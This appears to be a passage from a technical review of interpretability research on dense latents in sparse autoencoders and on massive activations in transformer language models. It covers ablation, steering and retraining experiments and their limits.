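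A low score can mean that a latent is noise or that the test doesn't suit it. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out that testing only whether a latent fires on a given text can't reveal that an explanation is too broad if the latent fires nearly everywhere, because there are hardly any texts on which it is inactive. McDougall and colleagues used this kind of yes-or-no test when they found that frequent latents in Gemma Scope 2 were slightly less interpretable.

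### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun and colleagues, whose paper calls dense latents "features, not bugs", tested the by-product explanation. If the training procedure creates dense latents, an SAE should learn some on any reasonable set of activations. If they come from particular directions in the residual stream, deleting those directions should stop dense latents from forming.

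The researchers trained a TopK SAE on activations from the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified its dense latents. The directions of these latents span a subspace, which contains every vector that can be made by combining them. They set the activations to zero within that subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE. They repeated the experiment with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 latents.

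The SAEs trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents. Dense latents appeared much as before in the control, so removing part of the activations doesn't by itself explain the result. Longer training didn't eliminate dense latents either, as their number levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports the same outcome after removing the subspace. It also compares SAEs trained from different random initializations and finds that the subspace is similar each time but the individual latents are not. A label for one dense latent may therefore not carry over to another SAE trained on the same model, even if both span the same subspace.

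Sun and colleagues give a likely reason for this. Sparsity normally pushes an SAE towards particular directions, because well-chosen directions let it reconstruct a token's activations with fewer latents. Dense latents are active together so often that this pressure is weak, and a mixture of two dense signals can reconstruct the activations about as well as the separate signals. For example, some of the latents they studied seemed to mix the distance from the last full stop with the distance from the last line break.

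The retraining experiment shows that the density is in the activations, but not that the model uses these directions. Deleting any directions along which the activations vary on most tokens would probably prevent dense latents from forming, even if no later layer used those directions. To find out whether the model uses them, researchers have to change the activations along these directions and see how the output changes.

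### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues confirmed that most dense latents have an opposite. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. For latent $i$, they computed an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \mathrm{sim}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(j)}) \cdot \mathrm{sim}(W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(j)})$$

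Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If another latent has an opposite encoder and an opposite decoder, the product is $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found scores near 1 only for opposites. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held in both Gemma and GPT-2 small, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

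The pairs arise because a latent's activation can't be negative in these SAEs. Suppose the residual stream's value along some direction is +3 on one token and −2 on the next. A single latent can represent the +3 but not the −2, so the SAE needs another latent pointing the opposite way, with an activation of 2.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this mathematically. It shows that when latents can't take negative values and the data lie along a single line, there is always an optimal dictionary with at most two latents, even if the data include an unusual cluster of values far out on the line. According to the paper, the pairs disappear with an activation function called AbsoluteTopK, which lets a latent take negative values.

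OpenAI's conjecture about failed optimisation therefore looks wrong for most pairs, since a perfectly optimised SAE would produce them too. The conjecture also requires both latents to fire on the same token, so that one can cancel the other's mistakes, but *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that the two latents of a pair never do. Still, finding a pair doesn't show whether the direction is meaningful, because the derivation applies to any quantity that varies along a line on most tokens, including noise.

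### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues examined the Gemma Scope SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B to find out what dense latents respond to. They defined six classes of dense latents and an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
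| Context-binding | The topic currently under discussion in a given text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction |
| Nullspace | Directions with almost no direct effect on the predicted token | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in the 10 directions that affect the output least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
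| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word type predicts whether the latent fires, with a score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

The position test used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens to compare the residual stream's value along the latent's direction with each token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Full stops and line breaks only approximate sentence and paragraph boundaries. In one case, the researchers inserted extra line breaks that didn't begin a new paragraph, and the paragraph latent did not respond to them, so it seems to track paragraphs rather than the line-break character. Position is clearly useful to represent on every token, because a full stop is much more likely after twenty words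 than after two.

The word-type test used about 200,000 tokens from a corpus in which linguists had marked every word's part of speech. Narrow categories such as "verb" predicted the latents' firing poorly. The broad group of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. Alphabet latents were dense only in the last layer. Of the 114 found there, 21 were dense. They made up a fifth of that layer's dense latents, which implies that only about 100 of the SAE's 16,000 latents were dense.

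The PCA class was small. In each layer, only one pair of latents consistently matched the first principal component, and other dense latents had little to do with the top five. If dense latents existed only because SAEs need to capture the largest sources of variance, many of them should line up with the top few components. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity neither removed the pair nor added many more like it. The pair's meaning is unclear.

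The classes are less distinct than they look in the table, because the researchers chose the cutoffs by judgement and some latents passed more than one test. Most of the tests are also correlational, and a latent can correlate with position without the model using it to track position. The evidence is stronger for one pair of nullspace latents and for the context-binding latents, because the researchers also intervened on these.

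### A pair that regulates the model's confidence

At the end of a transformer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Adding a vector in some directions hardly changes any score directly. Sun and colleagues call these directions the matrix's nullspace. A substantial part of the residual stream's length still lies there.

In the last layer's SAE, only 0.4% of latents passed the nullspace test, but three quarters of these were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Their activations on text were hard to interpret, and they mostly promoted odd tokens that rarely appeared in training. An analyst relying on examples and labels could easily have dismissed them as noise.

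In another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, Stolfo, Wu and Sachan had already linked dense latents to the nullspace of the unembedding matrix. With four colleagues, they had earlier found neurons that use this nullspace to adjust a model's confidence through normalisation. Adding a large vector in the nullspace makes the residual stream longer. RMSNorm divides by that length before the unembedding, so all the scores get smaller. Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which give probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the extra length halves the scores to 2 and 1, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The same token is still more likely, but the prediction is less certain. This uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread.

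To test whether dense latents play this role, Sun and colleagues removed information along individual nullspace directions and measured how the entropy of the model's predictions changed over 10,000 tokens. They used 50 randomly selected latents for comparison. One nullspace latent had a far larger effect than the others, and ablating it and its opposite lowered entropy. The pair's activation also correlated strongly with entropy from token to token.

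They then repeated the ablation with the RMSNorm scaling factor frozen at its original value. The change in entropy was much smaller, so most of the pair's effect runs through normalisation. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to regulate its confidence, but the control covers only one pair, and ablating some of the other nullspace latents had a negligible effect. The researchers speculate that some of these might be related to attention sinks.

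The result also matters for attribution graphs, because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the same kind of scaling factor when they build them. A graph of this model would include the pair's tiny direct effect on the scores but leave out most of its influence on confidence. Pruning the graph by influence would probably remove the pair.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Context-binding latents, which are most common in the middle layers, fire on long runs of consecutive tokens. They often seem to have a precise meaning within one text, but that meaning changes from text to text. In one article, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite fired on passages about the search for a buyer. In another article, one of the two fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference. Sun and colleagues propose that such a pair works like a register that records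 which of the text's topics is currently active.

They tested this by steering Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had fired. The model then continued the passage three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent. To steer it, they first removed whatever the residual stream already contained along the two latents' directions, then added a vector twice as strong as the target latent's earlier activation in that passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or whether it was unclear.

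An unsteered continuation may already be about one of the two topics, so the researchers looked only at cases where steering changed the judge's answer. The change went in the intended direction in 81.5% of these cases for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for a pair in layer 12.

They also had the judge compare the continuations with phrases on which the same latents had fired in other texts. If the latents had a fixed meaning, these phrases should have worked about as well as phrases from the same passage. For the 11 best-performing pairs, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when it used phrases from the same passage, but in 53–80% when it used phrases from other texts.

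This fits the register hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The latents might have a general meaning too abstract for the judge to recognise, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't easily rule this out. They also report only the cases in which the answer changed, so it's unclear how often steering had no effect.

If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why frequent latents get low interpretability scores. The standard method collects examples from many texts and looks for what they have in common. For one context-binding latent, this produced explanations such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", while examples from a single text produced explanations such as mentions of a particular band or book series. A latent that records the current topic would therefore get a low score from the standard method even if it worked perfectly.

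### Changes across layers, and what is still unexplained

Dense latents do different things at different depths. In the 26-layer model, dense latents for position in the sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those for position in the whole text occur throughout. Latents related to topics appear in the middle layers, and the last layers have many that act on the output. The share of latents that are dense is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers.

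Sun and colleagues also measured the angles between the dense subspaces of different layers, where 0° means that two subspaces coincide and 90° means that they are orthogonal. Layers 0–4 largely share one subspace, layers 10–22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. Subspaces built from randomly chosen non-dense latents were close to 90° apart for every pair of layers. The model evidently keeps using some of the same directions across many layers.

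The study's six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and the researchers suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer signals. The classes come from a single model of about 2 billion parameters, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer. The findings about pairs extend to GPT-2 small, but a model hundreds of times larger may not have the same six kinds of dense latent in the same proportions.

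### Training SAEs not to have dense latents

While some researchers tried to interpret dense latents, others looked for ways to prevent them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues first asked why the usual training objective allows them. JumpReLU SAEs are trained with an $L_0$ penalty, which is proportional to the number of latents active on each token. If latent $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the average number of active latents per token is the sum of all the $p_i$. The penalty therefore depends on the average firing frequency but not on how firing is distributed among the latents, so a few latents can fire very often without raising the penalty if the others are rare enough to compensate.

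Their remedy is to add a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Leaving out constant factors, the new penalty is

$$\sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the frequency above which the squared term dominates. The penalty is about the same as before for latents much rarer than $p_0$ and far larger for latents much more frequent. Using the squared term alone would be simpler, but it would penalise rare latents too little, and the SAE would end up with latents that all fire at similar rates.

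This changes what the SAE learns. For example, suppose some direction has a positive value on half of all tokens, and $p_0$ is 0.1. The SAE can represent these values with one latent, or divide the tokens among several latents that have the same direction but fire in different contexts.

| Latents used | Each fires on | $L_0$ penalty | Penalty with the squared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of tokens | 0.5 | 3.0 |
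| 5 | 10% of tokens | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1% of tokens | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The ordinary penalty is the same for all three options. With the squared term, the penalty for the single dense latent is more than five times the penalty for 50 rare ones, although the model's activations are identical in each case.

The researchers trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated frequent latents and barely affected the distribution of the others. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty at the same sparsity, but at least competitive with TopK and Gated SAEs.

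McDougall and colleagues adapted the method for Gemma Scope 2. Their main penalty keeps the number of active latents near a chosen target, and a secondary one targets latents that fire often. With an aggressive setting, no latent in the SAEs they plotted fired on more than 10% of tokens. Those SAEs have no dense latents by Sun and colleagues' definition, so an auditor using them doesn't need to filter latents by frequency.

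### Could the penalty break up something real?

In the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, one reader objected that frequent latents might form the basis of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable at first glance. Splitting them into rarer latents would then take the SAE further from the model's actual structure, even if the interpretability scores improved. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter at all. The ordinary sparsity penalty at least has a rationale in information theory, because it relates to how briefly the activations can be described.

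The researchers supported the penalty mainly with interpretability scores. They argued that a plain average over latents is misleading, because an SAE could have thousands of rare, easily explained latents and a few dense ones that do essentially all the reconstruction. They therefore weighted each latent's score by how often it fires. On this measure, SAEs trained with the penalty tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs seemed best when few latents were active. The unweighted scores showed no clear pattern.

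In reply to the objection, they agreed that it was "pretty plausible that something pathological like that is happening". They presented the penalty as an idea for others to try and didn't claim it was better. One of them argued that an improvised training method is acceptable if the final evaluation measures what people care about. The reader answered that automated interpretability scores don't reliably measure that.

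The later findings on Gemma 2 2B strengthen the objection by showing that at least some dense directions have a function, and that explanations based on examples from many texts work poorly for context-binding latents. If the penalty split such a latent into 50 rarer ones, each might fire on a narrower range of text and get a clearer label. The average score would rise, but the labels would not show that the 50 latents were parts of one mechanism.

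Neither DeepMind report measures where the information from the missing dense latents goes. It could move into rarer latents or into the reconstruction error. Reconstruction is slightly worse, so some of it may well end up in the error. The decoder bias can't hold it, since the bias is the same on every token and the activations along these directions vary. If each latent may fire on at most 10% of tokens, an SAE needs at least ten latents to represent a direction that matters on every token.

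Zhang and Wang show that SAEs sometimes split a direction in this way even without a frequency penalty, which they call feature sharding. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In one sample they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet their decoder directions are similar (a cosine of 0.74), and adding either one to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output. Of the pairs with similar decoder directions that Zhang and Wang analysed, about a fifth fired at largely separate positions.

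The same kind of analysis could settle what the frequency penalty does. Researchers could train two SAEs on the same activations, one with the penalty and one without, and identify the dense subspace of the unpenalized SAE. They could then check how well the penalized SAE reconstructs that subspace and whether it does so with many latents that share a direction. Comparing the two Gemma Scope releases wouldn't be enough, because they cover different models.

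### How common are very frequent latents?

Most existing SAEs are trained without a frequency penalty. Zhang and Wang surveyed more than 600 of them, including SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, and recorded how often each one's most frequent latent fired. The median was at least 99% for ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU and PAnneal SAEs, about 75% for BatchTopK and about 60% for TopK. Goodfire still used ReLU, an older type, in 2024. Judging by the survey, this was probably not a good way to avoid very frequent latents.

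Typically, only 0.02–0.04% of latents fired more than 90% of the time, or around three to seven latents in a dictionary of 16,000. The highest share was 10%, in a JumpReLU SAE for Pythia.

The pair explanation doesn't fit latents this frequent. If two opposite latents never fire together and one fires on 99% of tokens, the other can fire on at most 1%. The very frequent latents may instead represent something close to a constant. Zhang and Wang note that a model's activations cluster around an average direction, and that a latent whose encoder vector pointed close to that direction would fire on almost every input. Sun and colleagues found a group of very frequent latents whose decoder vectors align with the SAE's decoder bias. Such a latent could act as an adjustable version of the bias, adding more of the average activation on some tokens than on others.

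The most frequent latents also account for a large share of an SAE's activation. In the median SAE, the ten most frequent latents accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs for over 30%. This share increased with sparsity in 17 of 18 comparisons among SAEs for GPT-2 small, although each comparison involved only a few SAEs. One would expect this from a sparsity penalty that doesn't depend on how firing is distributed among latents.

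Zhang and Wang also tested whether the latents that contribute most are harder to interpret. To avoid the problem with yes-or-no questions, they had a language model read a latent's explanation and rank three texts by how strongly the latent fires on them. The ranking was exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most, and 64.1% for the others. This difference is small, and it wasn't significant for JumpReLU or Gated SAEs. It is also weak evidence about dense latents in particular, because a quarter of a 16,000-latent dictionary is about 4,000 latents, whereas the Gemma SAE at the retraining study's layer had only about 100 dense ones. Frequency can't fully explain the difference, since it remained when the researchers compared latents of similar frequency.

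### Giving dense structure its own component

Researchers could change the dictionary to represent dense structure directly instead of suppressing dense latents. Sun and colleagues recommend this and suggest SAEs that reserve part of their capacity for dense subspaces. Existing designs address parts of the problem.

Activation functions that permit negative values, such as AbsoluteTopK, let the SAE represent a dense direction with one latent instead of two. The direction is still dense, but an analyst doesn't have to work out that two latents belong together. Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training, so no latent has to represent it.

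The skip connections in Gemma Scope 2's transcoders handle the linear part of what an MLP does. McDougall and colleagues compared attribution graphs for one prompt and found that transcoders with skip connections needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the output. But a skip connection isn't specifically for dense structure, and an analyst would need another method to find out whether its matrix carries, for example, a position signal or a confidence signal.

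## What do massive activations do?

Researchers can study dense latents by looking at what they vary with from token to token. Massive activations hardly vary, so most of what researchers know about their function comes from overwriting them. Overwriting a handful of these values destroys some models' ability to predict text but changes almost nothing in others.

### Size and location

Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations in 2024 and gave the first systematic account of them, although earlier work had noticed very large values in GPT-2. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. In LLaMA2-70B, some exceeded 15,000.

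Each model has its massive activations in fixed dimensions (1415 and 2533 of 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B), but the kinds of token where they appear differ between models. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they appear only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appear at the first full stop or line break. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they also appear at other punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

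Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that massive activations appear at the first token because it is the only one that every other token can attend to, which makes it a reliable place to store something they all need. They suggest that full stops are also used because they carry little meaning, so little is lost if the model overwrites them.

In the LLaMA2 and Mistral models tested, massive activations kept largely the same values and positions after fine-tuning for chat, except that Mixtral-8x7B no longer had them at line breaks.

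### Setting four numbers to zero

In the ablation of LLaMA2-7B mentioned earlier, the researchers overwrote the four values in the second of the model's 32 layers, where the values first appear, and let the later layers run as usual. They then measured the model's perplexity on three collections of text and its average accuracy on five benchmarks of reading comprehension, common sense and school science. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

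| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
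| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Random guessing on the five benchmarks would score about 40%, so the models with their massive activations set to zero had lost all the ability that the benchmarks measure. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed but important biases.

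Massive activations are "fixed" only relative to their size. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation has a standard deviation of 141, which is small compared with its average but about 700 times the median activation magnitude. If this variation carried information, it would be the strongest signal in the residual stream at that token. Setting the values to their means removes the variation, and the table shows that this doesn't hurt ordinary text prediction.

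But an average over ordinary text can hide large errors on rare tokens. If the variation mattered for one token in 10,000 and removing it raised the loss there by 5, a huge increase, average loss would rise by only 0.0005, and a perplexity of 5.470 would become 5.473. The researchers also didn't measure refusals, honesty or any other behaviour that a safety audit would examine.

The test also leaves massive activations in their original positions. In LLaMA2-7B, the position of the second pair depends on where the first full stop or line break is, and texts with neither have only one pair. Overwriting the values with their means preserves this information.

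*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) also reports that these values vary little across inputs, but it measures them on realistic sentences and deliberately excludes unusual inputs. Its results therefore do not show whether the values stay constant on the strange prompts that people use to get around safeguards.

### How massive activations form and disappear

In March 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations appear in the output of block 4 of 64, which is the second layer's MLP. The researchers call this a step-up block. Some models have two step-up blocks, always near the beginning.

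Models of this kind use a gated MLP, which differs from the classic form:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. Both vectors grow in proportion to $x$, so their product can grow with the square of $x$.

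Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for the tokens in question, SiLU in LLaMA2-7B's step-up block changes its input very little. If one ignores SiLU altogether, each output dimension $k$ is a quadratic function of the input, with coefficients that come from the three weight matrices. For most dimensions this function has no strongly preferred direction. For the few dimensions with massive activations, one direction $s$ dominates, and it is nearly the same direction for all of them:

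$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 50 for one dimension and −30 for another. A token with $s \cdot x = 7$ gets values of 2,450 and −1,470, while a token with $s \cdot x = 0.5$ gets only 12.5 and −7.5. Massive activations occur at few tokens because few inputs point along $s$. The example also shows why the affected dimensions grow in magnitude together and keep a fixed ratio.

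The first token points along $s$ because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. It attends only to itself, so an attention block multiplies it by the same matrix in every text, which pushes it towards $s$. The researchers tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models. In each model, more than 98% of tokens developed massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so elsewhere. Most exceptions were rare characters that had probably seldom appeared in the training data. Full stops and line breaks are pushed towards $s$ in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

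The values then persist in the residual stream, because the middle blocks add values to these dimensions that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or more step-down blocks add almost the same values with the opposite sign, which cancels them. In LLaMA2-7B this happens in block 62.

The cancellation means that massive activations have little direct effect on the final prediction. Any other effect they have comes through the blocks in between. Only attention moves information between tokens, so zeroing values at the first token can damage predictions at later tokens only by changing what those tokens receive through attention.

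The middle blocks receive these values only after normalisation, which shrinks everything else at the token. LLaMA2-7B's massive activations average about 2,557 and −1,507 at the first token. Ignoring the learned scaling factors, RMSNorm turns these into roughly 55 and −33, and an entry of 0.2 into about 0.004. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector whichever word came first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this by comparing different tokens with massive activations, whose vectors pointed in various directions before the step-up block but had a cosine similarity close to 1 after it. The resulting near-constant key lets attention sinks form at these tokens.

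Normalisation may also remove most of the variation behind the standard deviation of 141. The two largest values in LLaMA2-7B both vary by about 5.5% of their average. If they rise and fall together, as the fixed ratio implies, RMSNorm divides the variation out. Raising both values by 5.5% still gives 55 and −33 after normalisation. Most of this variation, which looked like the strongest signal in the residual stream, would then never reach another block. That fits the finding that removing it does not hurt performance.

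### What triggers them

The claim that SiLU hardly matters was approximately true in only one of the six models that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They also found that a single dimension of the input to the step-up block acts as the trigger.

In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, dimension 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token after normalisation, while every other dimension of that token was between −2 and 2. At the other tokens, dimension 894 ranged from about −0.8 to 1.0. To test whether a large value in this dimension causes massive activations, the researchers fed the step-up MLP random numbers and swapped the largest one into dimension 894. The output had massive activations. When they swapped the largest number into dimension 0 or 1742 instead, the output had none. Since the inputs were meaningless, the effect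 must come from the MLP's weights.

In their explanation, the output is approximately $t^2$ times a fixed vector when the trigger value $t$ is large enough. In Llama-3.2-1B, nearly all of that vector comes from one column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, which has a few entries far larger than the rest. Scaling up this column produces the massive activations.

The two accounts differ on whether the trigger's sign matters. In the formula without SiLU, values of −8 and 8 have the same effect because both square to 64. With SiLU, a value of the wrong sign pushes the important gate close to zero, so the spike does not occur. Mao and colleagues accordingly find that the trigger has to be large and positive in some models and strongly negative in others. This correction changes the explanation of how massive activations start, but not of how they persist and cancel.

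*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces massive activations to one early layer. It lists this layer for ten models, from layer 2 in Mistral-7B to layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B layer matches the step-up block that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found. The title slightly overstates the result, though. When Shi and colleagues removed the MLP from the critical layer of Qwen3-4B, massive activations still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. When they instead removed the normalisation step before the MLP, massive activations remained but were much smaller. Other parts of the network can evidently produce large values too, even if this layer contributes the most.

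The rise, plateau and fall isn't universal either. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models in which some layers use full attention and the rest use linear attention, which needs less compute. In these models, massive activations spike before each full-attention layer and form plateaus in between.

### Do all models depend on them?

The zero-versus-mean experiment covered only two models from one family. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated it on a much wider range of models. They also included the start-of-text marker, which Sun, Chen and colleagues had left out by default. They calculated separate means for massive activations at the first token and at later tokens because the two groups differ in size. The table gives WikiText perplexity for eight of the models.

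| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the massive activations to their means was harmless in all eight models, so the finding that they are nearly constant generalises well. Zeroing them ruined the Llama models and Mistral, did moderate damage to Falcon-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and barely affected the last three, so the finding that they are crucial does not generalise. The effect differed even between the two sizes of Gemma 2.

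Owen and colleagues couldn't find a reliable way to predict which models zeroing would damage. They noticed that the damage tends to be worst where massive activations appear abruptly, stay level and vanish abruptly, as in LLaMA-2-7B. Zeroing tends to do less where the values build up in several steps. This may be because the researchers zeroed the values only once, where they first appear. If several blocks contribute, the later ones could rebuild much of what was removed, so a small effect wouldn't mean that the model can do without massive activations.

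The re-analysis also found exceptions to the usual locations. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, massive activations appeared at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". The Gemma 2 models had none unless the text began with the opening marker. This supports the earlier guess that Gemma Scope's SAE training excludes that marker because massive activations appear with it.

### Clamping whole dimensions

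Intervening at every layer would stop later blocks from rebuilding the values. Li (2026) did this on three models in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*. In each model, Li held the three dimensions with the largest massive activations at zero, or at the layer's median, and measured the loss and the attention sink at the opening marker. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so an increase of 1 in loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

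| Model | Attention to the opening marker, before | After clamping | Loss before | After clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping three random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B, clamping the massive dimensions nearly eliminated the attention sink and raised the loss above 11.8, which is what guessing uniformly among the model's 128,256 tokens would give.

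The sink remained in GPT-2 and Pythia, so in those models it doesn't depend on these three dimensions. Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes every token's position by rotating its queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia use an older kind of normalisation and handle position differently. Three models that also differ in size and training data are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

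The loss nevertheless rose sharply in GPT-2 and Pythia, so the clamped dimensions must do something there besides supporting the sink. The massive activations may not explain the increase, because clamping a dimension changes it at every token, including the many tokens where its value is ordinary and may carry information about the text. Owen and colleagues overwrote only the massive values and found little harm in most models without gated MLPs, a group that includes GPT-2.

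The contrast could arise because the massive activations matter in GPT-2 but grow back after a single overwrite, or because they don't matter and the damage comes from the other tokens. Clamping the dimensions at every layer, but only at the tokens with massive activations, would distinguish these explanations. Li also tested only eight sequences, though the effects were far larger than those in the random controls.

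### Could a model be trained without them?

A trained model can depend on massive activations even if a model with a different design would not have needed them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time.

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Largest activation |
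|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| A second normalisation step after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
| A squashing function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head that depends on the current input | 10.1 | 186 |
| Ungated MLPs | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| No penalty on large weights (weight decay) | 10.4 | 12,275 |

Three of the changes reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 25 without making the model any worse at predicting text. Removing weight decay tripled it, with no benefit. Replacing the gated MLPs made little difference, so the squaring mechanism produces massive activations efficiently but is not their root cause. Even models made only of attention blocks built up values above 600 over several layers. The researchers conclude that massive activations are a by-product of how current transformers normalise the residual stream.

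*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), by contrast, interprets its results as evidence that massive activations have a function. It tests whether they arise because the residual stream has to serve several purposes at once, by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer. Massive activations formed again inside the new channel, always at the first token, and penalties meant to keep the channel sparse made them larger.

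These results are compatible, because training can reliably produce massive activations when the architecture makes them useful and do without them when something else serves the purpose. But it is hard to predict which substitute will work. Sun, Chen and colleagues eliminated massive activations in GPT-2 by giving each attention head an extra learned key and value, with no loss in perplexity. When Owen and colleagues tried the same thing in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512. They reproduced the reduction in GPT-2, but their version did worse than the standard model on a common-sense benchmark, a difference that had not shown up in perplexity.

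### Effects beyond ordinary text prediction

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose that massive activations also make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. In a network with simple on-off neurons, each neuron switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. A small change can switch off a neuron whose sum is 0.1, but not if a massive activation adds a constant 5 to that sum. The researchers prove that a large enough activation keeps an input away from all points where a neuron switches on or off, provided that the activation dominates the vector and the neurons give it enough weight.

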